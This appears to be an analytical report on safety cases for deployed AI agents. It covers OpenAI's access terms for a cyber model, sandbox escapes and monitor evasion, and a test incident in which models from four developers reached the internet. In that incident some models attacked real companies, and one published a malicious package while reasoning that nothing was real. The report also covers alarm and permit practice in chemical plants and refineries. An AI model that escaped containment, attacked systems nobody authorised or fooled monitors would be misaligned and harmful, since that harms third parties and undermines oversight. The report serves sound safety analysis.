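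The terms are much looser about how the staff do the work. They do not require customers to isolate the agent from other systems, watch what it does or keep a log. OpenAI covers these in a list of best practices, which advises customers to run the agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), keep it away from the open internet and sensitive production systems, specify which systems it may touch, and add human oversight for riskier work. OpenAI "strongly" encourages customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's actions before they leave the sandbox, but does not require it. The onboarding guide also tells customers to name the person who runs the first job and the person who reviews it.

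For a safety case, OpenAI's requirements and recommendations are nearly the wrong way round. The required rules on sign-on and network addresses protect against thieves, and OpenAI can check them itself. It verifies the security setup before an organisation can use GPT-6 Cyber. Sandboxing and supervision are the controls that limit an agent that exceeds its instructions, but OpenAI mostly only recommends them. It can't credit a customer's sandbox just because it recommended one. It would need to know that the customer has a sandbox and that it contains the agent.

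Whether a sandbox holds depends on the model inside it. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI also built a test from 22 pieces of software similar to those that help contain its own agents. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of them and Astra broke ten. OpenAI notes that containers and virtual machines give it further layers of security, but an insurer may have fewer layers. A sandbox credited with a factor of 10 for last year's model could merit much less for this year's, even if the insurer has changed nothing. The same skill makes an agent dangerous and helps it escape, so the danger from the agent and the chance that the sandbox fails are not independent.

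The account controls have a similar weakness. A list of permitted addresses stops a thief who copies the insurer's key to a computer at home. It doesn't stop someone who has taken over an analyst's laptop inside the office network, and that person may also get through single sign-on because the analyst has already signed in. A safety case should therefore not multiply the credit for these two controls as if they failed independently. The hardware-key rule might help, but it applies to people who apply as individuals. Organisations follow separate onboarding rules, so the strength of the sign-on depends partly on how the insurer has set it up.

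### Monitoring and withdrawal

OpenAI continues to monitor customers after approving them. With Astra, it runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer's model uses a tool. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added or strengthened monitoring for actions beyond the user's authorisation, protections against stolen credentials, and checks that block some high-risk help even for approved customers. Customers who want zero data retention generally have to accept Private Safety Processing, which allows monitoring to continue while they hold the logs.

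These monitors have two limits. First, Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. This is weak evidence of how often evasion happens in ordinary work, because the tests were deliberately hostile and OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, even a perfect monitor could not show OpenAI whether some actions are authorised. If the insurer's agent starts to probe a payment service run by another company, OpenAI can see the probing but not whether that company has agreed to it, so it has to take the insurer's word for what is in scope.

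OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund, or first demand more documents and set new conditions. A customer that breaks the terms must cover the resulting third-party claims, without the usual cap on its liability. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt from it.

These powers give the insurer reason to be careful, and they put OpenAI in the middle position from the first section, with a contract and some means of inspection. But suspension only helps once someone has noticed the problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Someone who stole a key on Friday evening could in principle have the same result by Monday morning. OpenAI ran as many as 64 helper agents at once for this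 test, so the thief would run up a large bill, which the insurer might notice if someone checked it over the weekend.

The duty to report also has a gap. It plainly covers stolen credentials and work for a forbidden purpose, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that goes out of scope while an honest analyst uses it for an approved purpose. That case is the most pressing one, given the AI Security Institute's result. A safety case would need a term that names such events and sets a deadline for reporting them. Even then, a customer might hesitate to report, because it could lose its access and face a claim.

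### The argument for early access

OpenAI accepts that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misuse and misalignment. It argues that attackers will soon have such tools anyway, and that defenders have a short time to find and repair flaws first. Ordinary safeguards do hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models, and even GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's earlier model for vetted users, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests.

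The results so far support the defence. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web-page code, and Google has fixed the vulnerability they reported. They used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Some researchers think OpenAI is still too cautious. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that they told TechCrunch the limits on Blue leave them behind attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

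Early access is probably right for many of these organisations, and its benefits can justify accepting more risk. But the credit depends on whether a particular customer guards its keys and watches its agents, and the benefits of access are not evidence of that. OpenAI's own researchers found the flaws in Chrome and Firefox under the company's supervision, so the repairs are better evidence of what the models can do than of how safely outside customers use them.

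Ordinary Daybreak customers may not pass the access on, but to reach more defenders, OpenAI is expanding a partner programme through which security firms bring Daybreak's capabilities to their own clients. If the insurer buys from such a firm, OpenAI may have a contract with the firm but not with the insurer. The firm would then have to vet the insurer and check its controls, and OpenAI would need evidence that the firm does this well before claiming any credit for those controls.

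## Test environments run by an outside contractor

Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up, tests the hacking ability of AI models before their developers release them. During its tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. A test contractor works for the developer and uses the model only to measure it, so it is not a commercial deployer. The case is still relevant here because all four developers relied on another organisation to isolate the tests from the outside world.

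### An open connection that nobody checked

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test machines did have internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

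In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

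Anthropic found these break-ins only because it went looking after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic halted all its cyber tests and began searching its transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

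Those figures were too low. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs and meant that the fault had gone unnoticed for about six months, not the three that the July figures implied. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other case as severe.

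Anthropic had these transcripts all along, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it generally had software review only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that led to a break-in. But the open connection was presumably there in every run that used the faulty setup, so anyone who tested the connection could have found it on the first day.

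Network logs might also have revealed the outgoing traffic. US congressman Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such logs and whose job it was to review them, and complained that the company's first reply had not answered this. Anthropic has said that it and Irregular could both have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, which suggests that logs existed. Irregular plans better tools to handle what it calls "the extreme amount of data generated by the traffic", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

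### Who told whom

The companies' accounts of the discovery are consistent if Anthropic found the problem and told Irregular, which then checked the other developers' tests and warned them. Anthropic says it notified Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Meta says, in a statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, that it also learned of its incident from Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July.

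The public found out much more slowly. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta by 6 August. Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. For seven weeks, the escapes looked like separate events in the news.

Irregular now says that all four companies' breaches came from the same issue. *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Claims Journal, 2026) reproduces its earlier statement to Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. A commentary in SC Media describes the issue more narrowly, as one underlying issue in one test scenario. One scenario can't account for every incident, because Anthropic says that its first three each used a different one.

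The test environments probably had two faults. The first was an unintended internet connection, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported. The second was a fictional company name that matched a real domain. This explains the attacks by Opus 4.7 and by OpenAI's model, but not the malicious package. Irregular's post-mortem covers only the matching name, as The Record points out. Irregular normally checks that its fictional companies do not exist, but it missed this match because the domain was not widely known. Irregular also notes that someone can register a matching domain after the test's designers have checked the name.

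The companies also describe the open connection in different ways. Anthropic calls it both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration. A written specification would have helped if the two companies had different ideas of what the environment should allow, but it would not have prevented the open connection if they agreed and someone chose the wrong setting. Testing the connection would have caught the fault in either case.

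### One fault at four developers

This was a common-cause failure that spread across companies through a shared supplier. Suppose that each of the four developers has a 1% chance a year that the isolation around its tests fails. With four separate contractors whose failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in 100 million

If all four developers use one contractor and the same faulty setup, the chance that all four are affected is one in 100. Each developer's own risk is 1% whether or not they share a contractor, so a safety case that covers a single developer would look the same. The difference matters to outsiders, who are exposed to all four models at once.

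Sharing a supplier also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In June, Meta could have cited three other leading AI companies that used Irregular and had reported no trouble as evidence that its isolation was reliable. But none of them had noticed the open connection either. Because they shared a contractor, their reports were closer to one mistaken observation than to three independent ones.

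When clients share a contractor, one client's discovery can protect the others. Irregular told OpenAI about the fault two days after Anthropic raised the alarm. But all four of Irregular's clients had the chance to find the fault earlier, and it seems from the published accounts that only Anthropic found it for itself, after a scare about something else.

Constantin concludes that a single misconfigured environment makes this more about managing suppliers than about what AI models can do. That is right about the models' internet connection, but less convincing about what they did once they were online.

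### The safeguards that failed with it

Anthropic normally runs classifiers, programs that detect and block forbidden cyber work, on its released models. They were off in these tests because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Turning them off was reasonable only if the isolation held. Anthropic later ran the classifiers on transcripts of the first three incidents, and each flagged more than 40% of the model's turns. A single flag is enough to end a session. However, the classifiers also flagged the test instructions, so Irregular could hardly have run the exercise with them on.

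The false statement about the internet undermined the next safeguard, the model's own restraint. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. In July Anthropic largely took this reasoning at face value and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values.

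It has since withdrawn that claim. For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most of the reruns. So the false instruction and the models' recklessness together explain what happened.

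Anthropic's test results don't support crediting a model's restraint with a risk reduction factor of 10 in a safety case. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, a factor of 1.25. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, a factor of 3.3. The newer models' factor may be higher in a real environment, because they acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

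The false statement could also have made monitoring fail. Anthropic has a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, too few to have caught the incident. The model's written reasoning repeatedly claimed that nothing was real, which misled the monitor too. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

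A safety case that credited the isolation, the model's restraint and this monitor with reducing risk by a factor of 10 each would have claimed a total reduction of 1,000. With the connection open and Mythos 5 in the test, the true factor would have been close to 1. The model's restraint and the monitor both depended on "no internet access" being true, so the three safeguards were less independent than they appear.

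### What the companies changed

Anthropic said in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is the right approach for a developer that wants to credit another party's control. It is also realistic here, because Anthropic wrote the instructions, held the transcripts and could have refused to send Irregular a model until it had seen proof of isolation. Few developers have that much power over a paying customer.

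In August Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
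- Before the real test, the model tries to break out of the environment under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because models that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere.
- The instructions state which systems the model may attack, and express limits as orders instead of facts.
- A live monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

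Phrasing the restriction as an order is a clever fix, because "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would become false, and a model that noticed might then doubt the rest of the scenario. Using an order takes no extra work and makes the model's restraint less dependent on the isolation.

Outside tests have resumed under these practices, which Anthropic now describes as requirements. Anthropic also promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, but the August post does not mention testers sending it the results of their checks. A tester's commitment to verify isolation is better than OpenAI's recommendation that customers use a sandbox, but it is still a promise, and Anthropic was wrong about Irregular's environment before.

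OpenAI announced a review of its third-party testing, including isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test and how testers report incidents. CTech reports that Irregular disabled the affected test and expanded its manual review of what models do. Irregular also plans to keep better records of how it sets up its tests, and has promised a white paper on containment, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

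There is no independent account of the incidents yet, and nearly everything known about the fault comes from the companies involved. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. METR has not yet reported on the incidents, but it has since published two other pieces of work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The second, published in November, is about how AI speeds up Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

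### The right to trace past tests

The SC Media commentary proposes three contract terms for anyone who buys such tests. The tester would keep a dated record of each run, listing the environment version, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets and the active safeguards. The tester would have to tell a client about any serious fault in an environment used for the client's tests, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The client could also ask the tester to check which past runs had used the faulty setup.

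Anthropic's experience supports all three. It had to infer from transcripts which runs had internet access, missed some, and found the January incident only while collecting material for METR. With a reliable record of network access for every run, it could have looked this up. Irregular warned its other clients in July, but a contract that covered only each client's own tests might not have required it to do so.

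The record would have to come from a measurement. If Irregular's software had copied "isolated" from the test plan into each record, Anthropic would have had 141,006 records with the same mistake. Tracing also works only after the event. It shortens the time a fault lasts and helps the developer identify whom to warn, but it does not stop a model that is already online, so it does not count as a protection layer.

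### Which check would have justified the credit

The isolation's probability of failure on demand counts only the runs in which a model tried to reach the internet, because only those runs put a demand on it. Nobody has published how many there were, so six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, doesn't show that the isolation was reliable. Where the connection was open, the isolation would have failed on every attempt.

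The most useful check would have been a connection test before each run. A small program inside the environment tries to reach a server that Anthropic controls on the open internet, and if the request arrives, the run does not start. The program must also report the attempt over the environment's connection to the model, because a missing request could otherwise mean that nobody ran the program. Anthropic would then have its own evidence and would not need to rely on Irregular's description of the setup.

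Anthropic could measure how well the check works by asking Irregular to open routes to a harmless server, without telling the staff who run the tests, and counting how often the check stops the run. By the same reasoning as for planted alerts, 29 successes in a row would support a failure probability of 0.1, and 299 would support 0.01. Software could run that many trials in days. The planted routes would need to differ, since 299 trials of the same open connection would show only that the check detects that connection.

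A connection test doesn't show that the barrier would withstand a model trying to escape. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, and that environment would probably have passed a simple connection test. The supervised escape attempt in Anthropic's new practices addresses this risk, though one model's failure to escape is weak evidence that the next, more capable model would also fail.

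During the test, the best check is a monitor on outgoing traffic. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each, which would often have left time to step in. The UK's AI Security Institute showed that outside testers can detect and stop a problem during a test. In a cyber test that began on 25 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so it had to distinguish harmful traffic from legitimate traffic. Monitoring is easier in a sealed environment, where any outgoing connection except the one to the model is a fault.

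Three days would still have been too slow for the malicious package, which was online for only an hour. To earn credit against that kind of harm, the monitor has to block the connection automatically and alert a person afterwards. This matters even more when a test needs the internet, as Irregular argues some do because real attackers use it. Isolation earns no credit in those tests, so containment depends entirely on the monitor.

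The monitor also needs its own way to recognise the target. A monitor that identified the fictional company by name would have approved the attack on the real company with the same name. A list of permitted network addresses would have prevented this. Irregular already had one, because its instructions to the model included the simulated target's internal addresses.

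## Alarm response by staff in chemical plants

Since at least the 1990s, chemical companies have had to decide how much credit to give staff for responding to alarms. They normally assume that the response reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most, and in many cases they give it no credit. An AI developer can learn more from the conditions for giving this credit than from the number.

### Layer of protection analysis

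The method behind the number is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, developed with Dow and other companies. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) sets out the steps. An analyst chooses one accident, such as a fuel tank overflowing, and estimates how often each event that could start it occurs. The analyst multiplies each frequency by the probability of failure on demand of every independent protection layer, adds up the results and compares the total with a target. If the total is too high, the company adds a layer or improves an existing one.

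A human error can start the accident. In Chambers' example, staff direct a delivery to the wrong tank one time in 200. With 50 deliveries a year, that is 0.25 errors a year, or one every four years.

Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a vessel that bursts if it overfills with liquid. Its automatic level control fails about 0.1 times a year. Suppose first that the vessel has a separate high-level alarm, and that the operator fails to stop the flow one time in ten. A relief valve, which opens by itself under pressure, fails one time in 100:

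0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts a year

That is one in 10,000 years. But the alarm on Beedle's vessel belongs to the same level control that has just failed. If the control wrongly registers a low level, the alarm stays silent and the operator has nothing to answer. The alarm's probability of failure is then 1:

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 bursts a year

The vessel now bursts ten times as often, and no amount of operator training would change that.

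An analyst can still credit the same alarm against a different cause. Beedle's vessel may also overfill because an operator makes a mistake when filling it by hand, and the alarm should work then. He credits it with a factor of 10, which is generous if the same operator makes the mistake and responds to the alarm. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, would refuse the credit in that case, because whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness or distraction, may still be affecting the operator when the alarm sounds.

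After allowing for the chance that someone is nearby, Beedle estimates that the two causes together would lead to 0.00012 deaths a year. The company's target is 0.000001, so it needs another layer of protection that reduces the risk by a factor of about 120. A second person answering a second alarm could be credited with far less than that, so Beedle's example uses an automatic system that vents the pressure.

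### When a person counts as a layer

In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to stop the accident as one layer of protection. If a company claims that this layer reduces risk by a factor of more than 10, the whole layer has to meet BS EN 61511, the engineering standard for automatic safety systems.

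That guidance does not specify how reliable the operator is. Elsewhere, HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action. It accepts that 0.01 may be achievable if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that they work.

The layer also has to be independent. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives three situations in which HSE would refuse any credit:

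- The operator relies on the sensor and alarm of the ordinary control system.
- The operator has to use a valve or other final device that belongs to another credited layer.
- The operator has other demands on their time.

An analyst can easily overlook the operator's workload, because he or she can find a shared sensor on a diagram but has to visit the control room to learn how busy the operator is.

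The standard allows layers to share a part if that part is much less likely to fail than the rest of the layers, although companies may find this hard to demonstrate. Beedle thinks analysts often apply the independence rule too strictly. For example, two control loops in the same computer system may use separate input and output cards, which makes a fault that disables both very unlikely.

The operator also needs enough time. Bridges and colleagues require the operator to be able to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it, all within a time limit. They prefer a limit of no more than half the time the process takes to reach the accident. The limit should also exceed ten minutes if the operator has to go into the plant to respond, or five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room.

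Suppose that a tank will overflow 40 minutes after the alarm sounds, which gives the operator a limit of 20 minutes to respond. If the operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, ten to diagnose the problem and six to close the valve, the response takes 17 minutes and is within the limit. If there is no alarm and the operator finds high levels only on a round every four hours, the response gets no credit, because noticing the problem could take up to four hours.

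### What the company has to show

HSE's published expectations, the industry guide EEMUA 191 and the international alarm standard IEC 62682 call for similar evidence. HSE summarises EEMUA 191, and *Final element failure alarms, are they an essential feature* (Kemble, 2022) summarises IEC 62682.

- Defined response: each safety alarm has a simple written procedure that is the same every time.
- Training: operators learn the response before they take responsibility for the alarm, and repeat the training later.
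- Testing: staff test the alarm periodically and record its settings, the method, the result and who did the test.
- Workload: the company states how much work it expects the operator to handle and how well, and then verifies both.
- Records: the company keeps an audit trail when someone temporarily suppresses an alarm, and arranges a substitute if the alarm will be out of service for more than one shift.

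Even when a company claims a risk reduction factor of only 10 or less, HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity* still calls for competent staff, a clear specification, regular testing and control over changes. A company can therefore claim at most a factor of 10 for a well-managed alarm, and should claim less for one that nobody tests.

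### What HSE found after Buncefield

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour ignited. The explosion destroyed much of the site and damaged nearby buildings. The industry and its regulators then chose layer of protection analysis as the method for similar depots to work out how much overflow protection they needed.

HSE gave 15 of the resulting analyses to its laboratory, where Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven in detail and compared data from all 15. At 11 of the 15 depots, both protection layers were alarms that an operator had to answer. The other four had an automatic shut-off as the second layer.

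The most common fault, found in all 15 analyses, was taking numbers from the standard's tables without showing that they suited the site. Analysts usually gave operators a failure probability of 0.1 in this way. Many analyses also failed to show that their layers were independent, and the same level sensor or control computer often seemed to serve more than one layer. Only one analysis tested how much its result depended on its assumptions, and it varied only one assumption.

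One depot, which the reviewers call Company G, made several of these mistakes. It listed a failure of the tank gauge as a possible cause of an overflow, then took credit for alarms that depended on the same gauge. It also multiplied its estimated risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these cut the estimate by a factor of 10 for measures that do not stop a tank from overflowing, and the reviewers suggested removing both. Training should affect the estimate for the operator's response, so crediting it separately risks counting it twice.

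Company G was more cautious about the operator and assumed a failure probability of 0.3. The reviewers thought this was reasonable if the operator had no other tasks at the time, so it might be too optimistic for a busy operator.

The reviewers worked from the companies' documents and took them at face value, so they may have mistaken some gaps in the paperwork for gaps in protection. The errors also did not always lead to bad decisions. Eleven of the analyses recommended a new or replacement safety system, typically one that would close the tank's inlet valve automatically.

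In 2009 a joint group of industry and regulators published guidance titled *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Its list of common failings begins with over-optimistic estimates of human error and double counting of the benefit from operators. Regulators then requested new analyses from the 50 British sites with relevant tanks.

These were better supported in some cases, but Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, still found serious errors. Some analyses claimed that an operator would make a mistake only one time in 1,000. In one, an operator read the tank gauge and a colleague checked the reading by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each a failure probability of 0.001 and multiplied them:

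0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

People who work together are rarely that independent. The colleague may expect the first reading to be right, or both may be rushing to finish before the end of a shift. If the colleague caught only half of the first operator's mistakes, the combined figure would be one in 2,000, which is 500 times worse.

Chambers and Pearson also found that none of the analyses listed a human factors specialist among the people involved. One engineer said his company had always used the same error rates, but he couldn't say where they came from.

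### Drills and alarm floods

Few companies have published measurements of how well their staff respond to alarms. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. The drills covered 12 alarms on various shifts. In 98 tests, every operator responded correctly and in time. Average response times ranged from about two to seven minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. Each test took less than 15 minutes to run.

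If the tests were independent and similar enough to combine, 98 successes would support a failure probability of about 0.03. The evidence for any single alarm is much weaker, because no alarm was tested more than 12 times, and supporting a failure probability of 0.1 takes 29 successes in a row. The companies think they can combine the results because operators performed equally well across alarms.

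The larger problem is that the card replaced the alarm, so the operators did not have to notice a signal among many others. The card also gave the time limit. The drills are good evidence that trained staff know what to do once they recognise the alarm, but not that they will recognise it.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former HSE inspector, describes a 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. A lightning strike upset the plant and set off an alarm every two or three seconds for hours. The operators missed that liquid was building up in a vessel, which overfilled and caused the explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. Most of the plant's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, including many that only gave information.

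Engineers call this an alarm flood. EEMUA 191 recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Milford Haven had about 25 a minute. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, investigators of an incident before the plant's major accident in 1998 counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift.

Alarm floods make the operator's response less independent of the original fault, and a wiring diagram does not show this dependence. The fault that makes one alarm important often sets off hundreds of others, so the operator is least able to respond when the response matters most. Average alarm rates can hide these floods, and Nixon and Johnson, who inspect human factors for HSE, warn that relying on such metrics alone may conceal the actual workload.

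### Should well-drilled staff earn more?

Bridges and colleagues complain that many companies refuse to credit people at all because people make mistakes, although instruments fail too. A person can also recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

A formula adapted from a method for nuclear plants estimates an operator's failure probability from practice and working conditions. With the other inputs at their normal settings, an operator who practises a response once a year would fail about 2% of the time. Practising every three months would reduce that to about 1%, which would justify a risk reduction factor of 100. Dow developed a similar tool. Stack and Delanoy say in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* that it can indicate whether a factor of more than 10 might be possible, though a factor of 100 is outside its scope.

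In a related argument, Beedle says that analysts choose a cautious number at every step, and the errors accumulate until a company has to buy equipment that reduces the risk very little. He calculates that once a company has reduced the risk of a single death to one in 100,000 years, it can justify spending only about £4,000 more. Inflated estimates may therefore divert money from more dangerous parts of the plant.

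The formula also shows why HSE is reluctant to allow more. It multiplies the failure probability by 20 for an extremely tired operator, for instance after more than 80 hours of work in a week. Someone who practises every three months would then fail about 20% of the time, too often for any credit under the consultants' own rule. Chambers and Pearson point out more generally that reliability can change from hour to hour and from one operator to the next, so a good long-term average may be a poor guide to a particular night. In his 2016 talk, Chambers added that even a record of past performance may not be enough, because it is hard to establish that operators stay as reliable as they were when someone assessed them.

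Better drills would not improve the hardware either. If the sensor and alarm together fail one time in ten and the operator only one time in 100, the probability that the layer fails is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.11

The factor is about 9, even with an excellent operator. HSE requires the company to upgrade the sensor, the alarm and the valve as well before it claims a higher factor.

Even Bridges and colleagues, who had 98 successes and no failures, limit the credit to a factor of 10. They say the best realistic failure rate for diagnosing and answering a critical alarm is one in ten "or a little better". This limit seems right. Drills are good evidence for a claimed factor of 10, but they would justify a higher one only if they also tested whether busy operators notice the alarm.

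### Reviewing AI alerts

The rule about time also applies to a deployer's staff who review AI alerts, but it is harder to satisfy. A tank fills at a known rate, while an AI agent may leave anything from months to minutes for a response, so the developer would have to justify the credit separately for slow and fast harms. The independence rule applies too. Anthropic's monitor was not independent, because the model's own written reasoning misled it, and so it resembled the alarm on the failed level control. Drills may work better than in a chemical plant, because planted alerts can test whether staff notice an alert on a busy night, which the cards left out. But the factor of 10 does not carry over without new evidence. It depends on a known fault with a written response, and Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a response that requires someone to diagnose a new kind of fault. Many AI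 alerts require such a diagnosis, since the reviewer has to work out what an agent was doing and whether anyone had authorised it. A developer could reasonably seek a factor of 10 for a narrow alert with a fixed response, such as cancelling a key that appears on a public website, but should start from no credit for alerts that ask staff to judge unfamiliar behaviour.

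## Permits, maintenance and management scores in refineries

Staff who answer alarms can stop an accident that has already begun, but much of what keeps a refinery or an oil platform safe happens earlier, when a crew isolates a pump before opening it or an inspector finds a thinning pipe before it leaks. Since the 1980s, regulators and companies have tried to measure how much this routine work reduces risk. Some now score the quality of a site's management and use the score to raise or lower the site's estimated failure rates.

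### What a permit records

A permit to work is a document that authorises certain people to do a specific job within a set time. It describes the work, how the crew will do it and the precautions they need. HSE's *Permits to work* (2025) requires signed declarations from the people who authorise the work, those who do it and, where necessary, those who hand it over between shifts. The person who issued the permit declares the equipment ready for normal use before it goes back into service.

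Suppose a crew has to replace the seal on a pump. The permit records that operators have closed the valves on both sides, drained the pump and cut its power. If the job runs past the end of the shift, the night operators can see from the permit that the pump has been taken apart.

This works only if the night operators find the permit and read it. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe. It advises companies to display permits so that staff can check which equipment is under maintenance, and to link the permits for related jobs. A supervisor with 30 crews waiting at the start of a shift may well sign a permit without looking at the pump. HSE also suggests spreading permits through the day, or providing more people to authorise them at busy times.

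Permits need different treatment from alarms in a layer calculation, because a permit is meant to prevent the dangerous event, whereas an alarm response stops it from getting worse. If an analyst's estimate of how often a crew opens a live pipe already includes permit mistakes, crediting the permit as a protection layer would count it twice.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed it and killed 167 people, two of them rescuers.

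The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. Pump A was out of service under a permit for maintenance that had not yet started. Under a second permit, another crew had removed the pump's pressure relief valve and fitted a metal plate over the opening. The crew did not finish the work by the end of the shift, so their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day without telling the operators.

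At about 21:45 pump B stopped. The night operators knew about the first permit and reasonably thought they could restart pump A. They did not know that the valve one floor above the pump was missing. When they tried to restart the pump, condensate leaked from the loose plate and ignited. The public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen found this the most likely explanation, but could not be certain because most of the physical evidence sank and key witnesses died.

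An operator who looked for the second permit might not have found it. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, not the control room, and filed them by trade instead of location (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018). To find all the work on pump A, an operator would have had to search each trade's files. The two permits also did not refer to each other, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005).

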